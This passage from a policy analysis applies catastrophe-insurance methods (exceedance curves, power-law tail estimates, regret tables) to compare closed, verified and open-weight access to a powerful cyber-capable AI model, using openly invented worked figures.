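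The study assumes that attackers can get the AI and that defenders do not respond to it. Comparing access arrangements therefore also requires estimates of the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards and the value of what defenders could do with the same tools. The researchers warn that people are bad at estimating extreme losses intuitively. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and see more value in learning where experts disagree.

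### Catastrophe models

Insurers have long had to estimate losses larger than any in their records. *Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Catastrophe Insurance Tail-Risk Pricing* (2026) dates catastrophe models to the 1990s, when Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake showed the weakness of relying on past claims. These models combine the frequency and strength of possible disasters, the damage each would do, and the share that insurers would pay.

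The main output is an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance that losses will be higher than any chosen amount. Analysts can also calculate a tail average, or expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst years. Suppose a defence programme loses 1 unit in 90% of years, 20 units in 9%, and 1,000 units in 1%:

- The average loss is 12.7 units a year.
- The chance of losing more than 10 units is 10%, and the chance of losing more than 100 is 1%.
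- The average over the worst 5% of years is 216 units.

Another programme might lose exactly 12.7 units every year. Its average loss would be the same, but its tail average would be only 12.7, so a government that could not absorb a loss of 1,000 units would have good reason to prefer it.

#### The size of the largest cyber losses

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) estimated how often cyber losses larger than any on record might occur. Only four events between 2020 and 2024, including the CrowdStrike outage, met their billion-dollar threshold. They added more than 150 smaller events from insurance claims, each with at least two victims, and ranked all the events by a weighted count of victims because the claims did not show full economic losses.

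The data fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, here five to seven. If the pattern holds beyond the recorded range, an event 100 times as large as the largest of 2020–2024 would occur about once every 206 years. The researchers estimate that such an event would cost about $200 billion, which would add roughly $1 billion to expected annual losses.

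The 206-year figure is very rough. When Henderson and colleagues repeated the calculation on random resamples of their data, the results had a standard deviation of 621 years. A different curve, the log-normal, fitted the data about as well and would make the largest losses rarer. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses a log-normal curve for the cost of incidents but acknowledges that the curve understates extreme losses.

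With a power law this flat, expected loss has no limit unless something caps the size of a disaster. An event ten times as large is only five to seven times as rare, so it contributes more to expected loss than the smaller event does, and the same is true of each further tenfold increase. Henderson and colleagues think a cap probably exists. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, companies that had not been hit shut down their computers to protect them. But an estimate of expected loss then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the cap.

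#### Losses when a shared provider fails

*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models the failure of a cloud provider, and its method could also apply to an AI provider. The paper distinguishes ordinary years, when customers suffer separate interruptions, from a stressed case in which a provider fails for all its customers at once. Each customer's loss depends on how much it relies on the provider, how long the outage lasts, how soon a backup starts and how long recovery takes.

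Suppose a company loses 100 units a day when it cannot use the provider. The outage lasts five days, and a backup that halves the loss starts after one day. The company loses 100 units on the first day and 50 on each of the next four, or 300 in all. If the daily loss then falls steadily to zero over two days of recovery, the company loses another 50, for a total of 350. Without the backup, it would lose 600. The method shows the value of a fallback, but the stressed case assumes that the provider fails, so analysts need another way to estimate how often that would happen.

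More years of incident data may not solve that problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that incident records mostly reflect attackers who want money and strike individual victims. An attacker who wants disruption would choose the system everyone shares. If such an attacker has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 10,000 units, and losses otherwise stay below 100, the average loss over the worst 1% of years is 10,000 units. An analyst with data only on profit-seeking attacks would estimate it at less than 100.

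### Comparing three arrangements

The following comparison uses invented inputs to show how the loss equation works. All figures are yearly losses relative to the ideal described earlier. For rare losses, the table shows the probability of the loss multiplied by its size.

| Term | Closed list | Verified access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (M) | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Provider compromise (C) | 2% × 600 = 12 | 2% × 700 = 14 | 0 |
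| Political cut-off (P) | 10% × 60 = 6 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 0 |
| Correlated failure (F) | 1% × 600 = 6 | 1% × 900 = 9 | 3 |
| Harm to the excluded (X) | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| **Total** | **74** | **63** | **68** |

Open weights still cause some exclusion, because many organisations cannot afford the chips. They also cause some correlated failure, because users share the model's blind spots. Verified access has the lowest total, but only by 5 units. The next table shows how the totals change when one assumption is changed at a time.

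| Changed assumption | Closed list | Verified access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | **63** | 68 |
| Software makers' patches cut harm to the excluded by two thirds | **44** | 50 | 65 |
| The yearly chance of provider compromise is 5%, not 2% | 92 | 84 | **68** |
| Attackers and defenders already have a similar open model | 24 | 24 | **16** |
| Open weights cause twice as much misuse | 74 | **63** | 128 |
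| Verification lets through twice as much misuse | 74 | 78 | **68** |

The choice between a closed list and verified access depends mainly on how well the chosen defenders protect everyone else. The closed list does better if the defenders' patches reduce harm to those left off it by more than about 44%. A few large software makers might manage that for ordinary computers, but probably not for hospitals with old equipment and no one to install the patches.

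The comparison with open weights depends on misuse and provider compromise. If the yearly chance of compromise is above about 2.7%, open weights do better than verified access. We cannot tell from a record with no confirmed thefts whether the real chance is 1% or 10%, so the record doesn't show which option is better.

A similar open model reduces the misuse that a new release would add, the value of stolen weights and the harm of being excluded. The table assumes that each falls by 80%. An analyst who lowered only the misuse estimate would overstate the harm of exclusion, because outsiders could use the open model too.

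### When a restriction stops being worthwhile

The comparison so far treats a year as a single period, but the benefit of a head start declines as attackers catch up. Suppose a restriction brings a benefit of 10 units in its first month, and this halves every four months. The lasting risks cost a steady 2 units a month. After t months, the monthly benefit is:

benefit = 10 × 2^(−t/4)

The restriction's monthly benefit falls below its steady cost of 2 units after 4 × log₂(5), or about 9.3, months. From then on, each extra month does more harm than good. The date depends on the risk estimate. The restriction remains worthwhile for 13.3 months if the steady cost is 1 unit a month, and for 5.3 months if it is 4 units.

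A provider that looked only at the cumulative total could keep the restriction in place far too long. By month 9.3, the programme has produced about 46 units of benefit and 19 of losses. The net total would stay positive until about month 29 because the early gains would offset the later losses.

If a stronger model came out every six months and returned the monthly benefit to 10 units, the benefit would never fall below about 3.5, and the restriction would always seem worth renewing. This holds only if each model gives defenders as many new flaws to repair as the last one, and if the monthly loss stays at 2 units even as the provider's systems and findings become more valuable to steal.

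Evidence from Project Glasswing supplies only part of what is needed to estimate the benefit. Mosk estimates that members with access disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, but he points out that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws within a month of publication. If they would have exploited the same share of the extra flaws, and each exploited flaw would have cost $5 million (an invented figure), the benefit would be about $33 million a month. At 0.2%, it would be less than $5 million. Mosk's data do not show which share is closer to the truth.

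### Losses that resist pricing

Some losses have a natural unit but no credible probability. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues chose casualties as the unit but made no estimate because there was too little evidence. Existing tests mostly measure whether AI can help with planning and scientific literature. No agreed tests exist for later stages, such as stabilising and spreading an agent, where practical skill and physical obstacles matter more. A biological version of the three-way comparison would therefore be almost entirely guesswork.

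The loss of political liberty is difficult to value in money, even if we know its probability. Free elections have no market price, and no payment could compensate a population that had lost them. The population would also lose the means of correcting its government's other mistakes.

Suppose exclusive access to a much stronger model created a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a lasting dictatorship. Valuing that loss at 10,000 units would add 1 unit a year to the closed list's total, while valuing it at 10 million would add 1,000 units a year and outweigh everything else in the comparison. There is no objective way to choose between the two values, so including either would make the total look more precise than it is.

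Another approach is to leave liberty out of the sum and instead limit which arrangements are acceptable. A legislature might require that no single official could withdraw access from every court, newspaper and opposition group that needed it. In the case where patches protect most outsiders, this limit would rule out the closed list and raise the expected loss from 44 to 50 units a year. Decision-makers would then have to judge whether the added political protection justified the extra 6 units, which is easier than assigning a value to liberty itself.

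Adding up losses also hides who bears them. The same amount of harm counts equally whether it falls on a rural hospital or a cloud company, although the hospital may be less able to recover and had no say in who got access.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

The standard rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, using the best available probability for each case. This uses all that people know, but the answer can look reliable even when nobody has good reason to believe the probabilities behind it.

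In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed nine arguments that attackers have an advantage in cybersecurity, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He concluded that the subject was too varied for a single answer on which side AI would help. He also notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by six orders of magnitude.

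An alternative is to choose an option that does reasonably well under most assumptions. One way to do this uses regret, the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option in the same case. If open weights result in a loss of 128 units and the best option, verified access, results in a loss of 63, the regret for open weights is 65. The chosen option is the one with the smallest maximum regret across all cases.

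| Arrangement | Cases in which it does best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | 1 of 6 | 24 |
| Verified access | 2 of 6 | 16 |
| Open weights | 3 of 6 | 65 |

Open weights do best most often, but they do much worse than the alternatives when misuse is high. Verified access is never more than 16 units worse than the best option. Commey counted how often each policy came out ahead across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, but such a count doesn't show how much worse a policy is when it isn't the best.

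Ranking the options by expected loss can give a different answer. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to the case with a similar open model and 6% to each of the other five. Open weights then have an expected loss of about 35 units, compared with 37 for verified access and 39 for the closed list. Someone who trusts those probabilities should choose open weights, but someone who thinks they could easily be wrong has reason to prefer verified access.

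The regret rule doesn't need probabilities, but its result depends on which cases are in the table. Adding a case in which the yearly chance of provider compromise is 15% would raise the largest regret to 84 for the closed list and 86 for verified access. Open weights would then be the choice, because their largest regret would still be 65. Deciding whether 15% is plausible enough to include is itself a rough judgement about probability.

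Both rules also need to account for whether the provider can change course later. A provider that starts with verified access and later finds that a similar open model has spread can still release its own weights, and it will have lost about 8 units for each year it waited. If it publishes the weights first and misuse turns out to be twice as high as expected, it cannot recall them. The extra loss of 65 units a year would continue until defenders repaired the flaws or newer models made the copies irrelevant.
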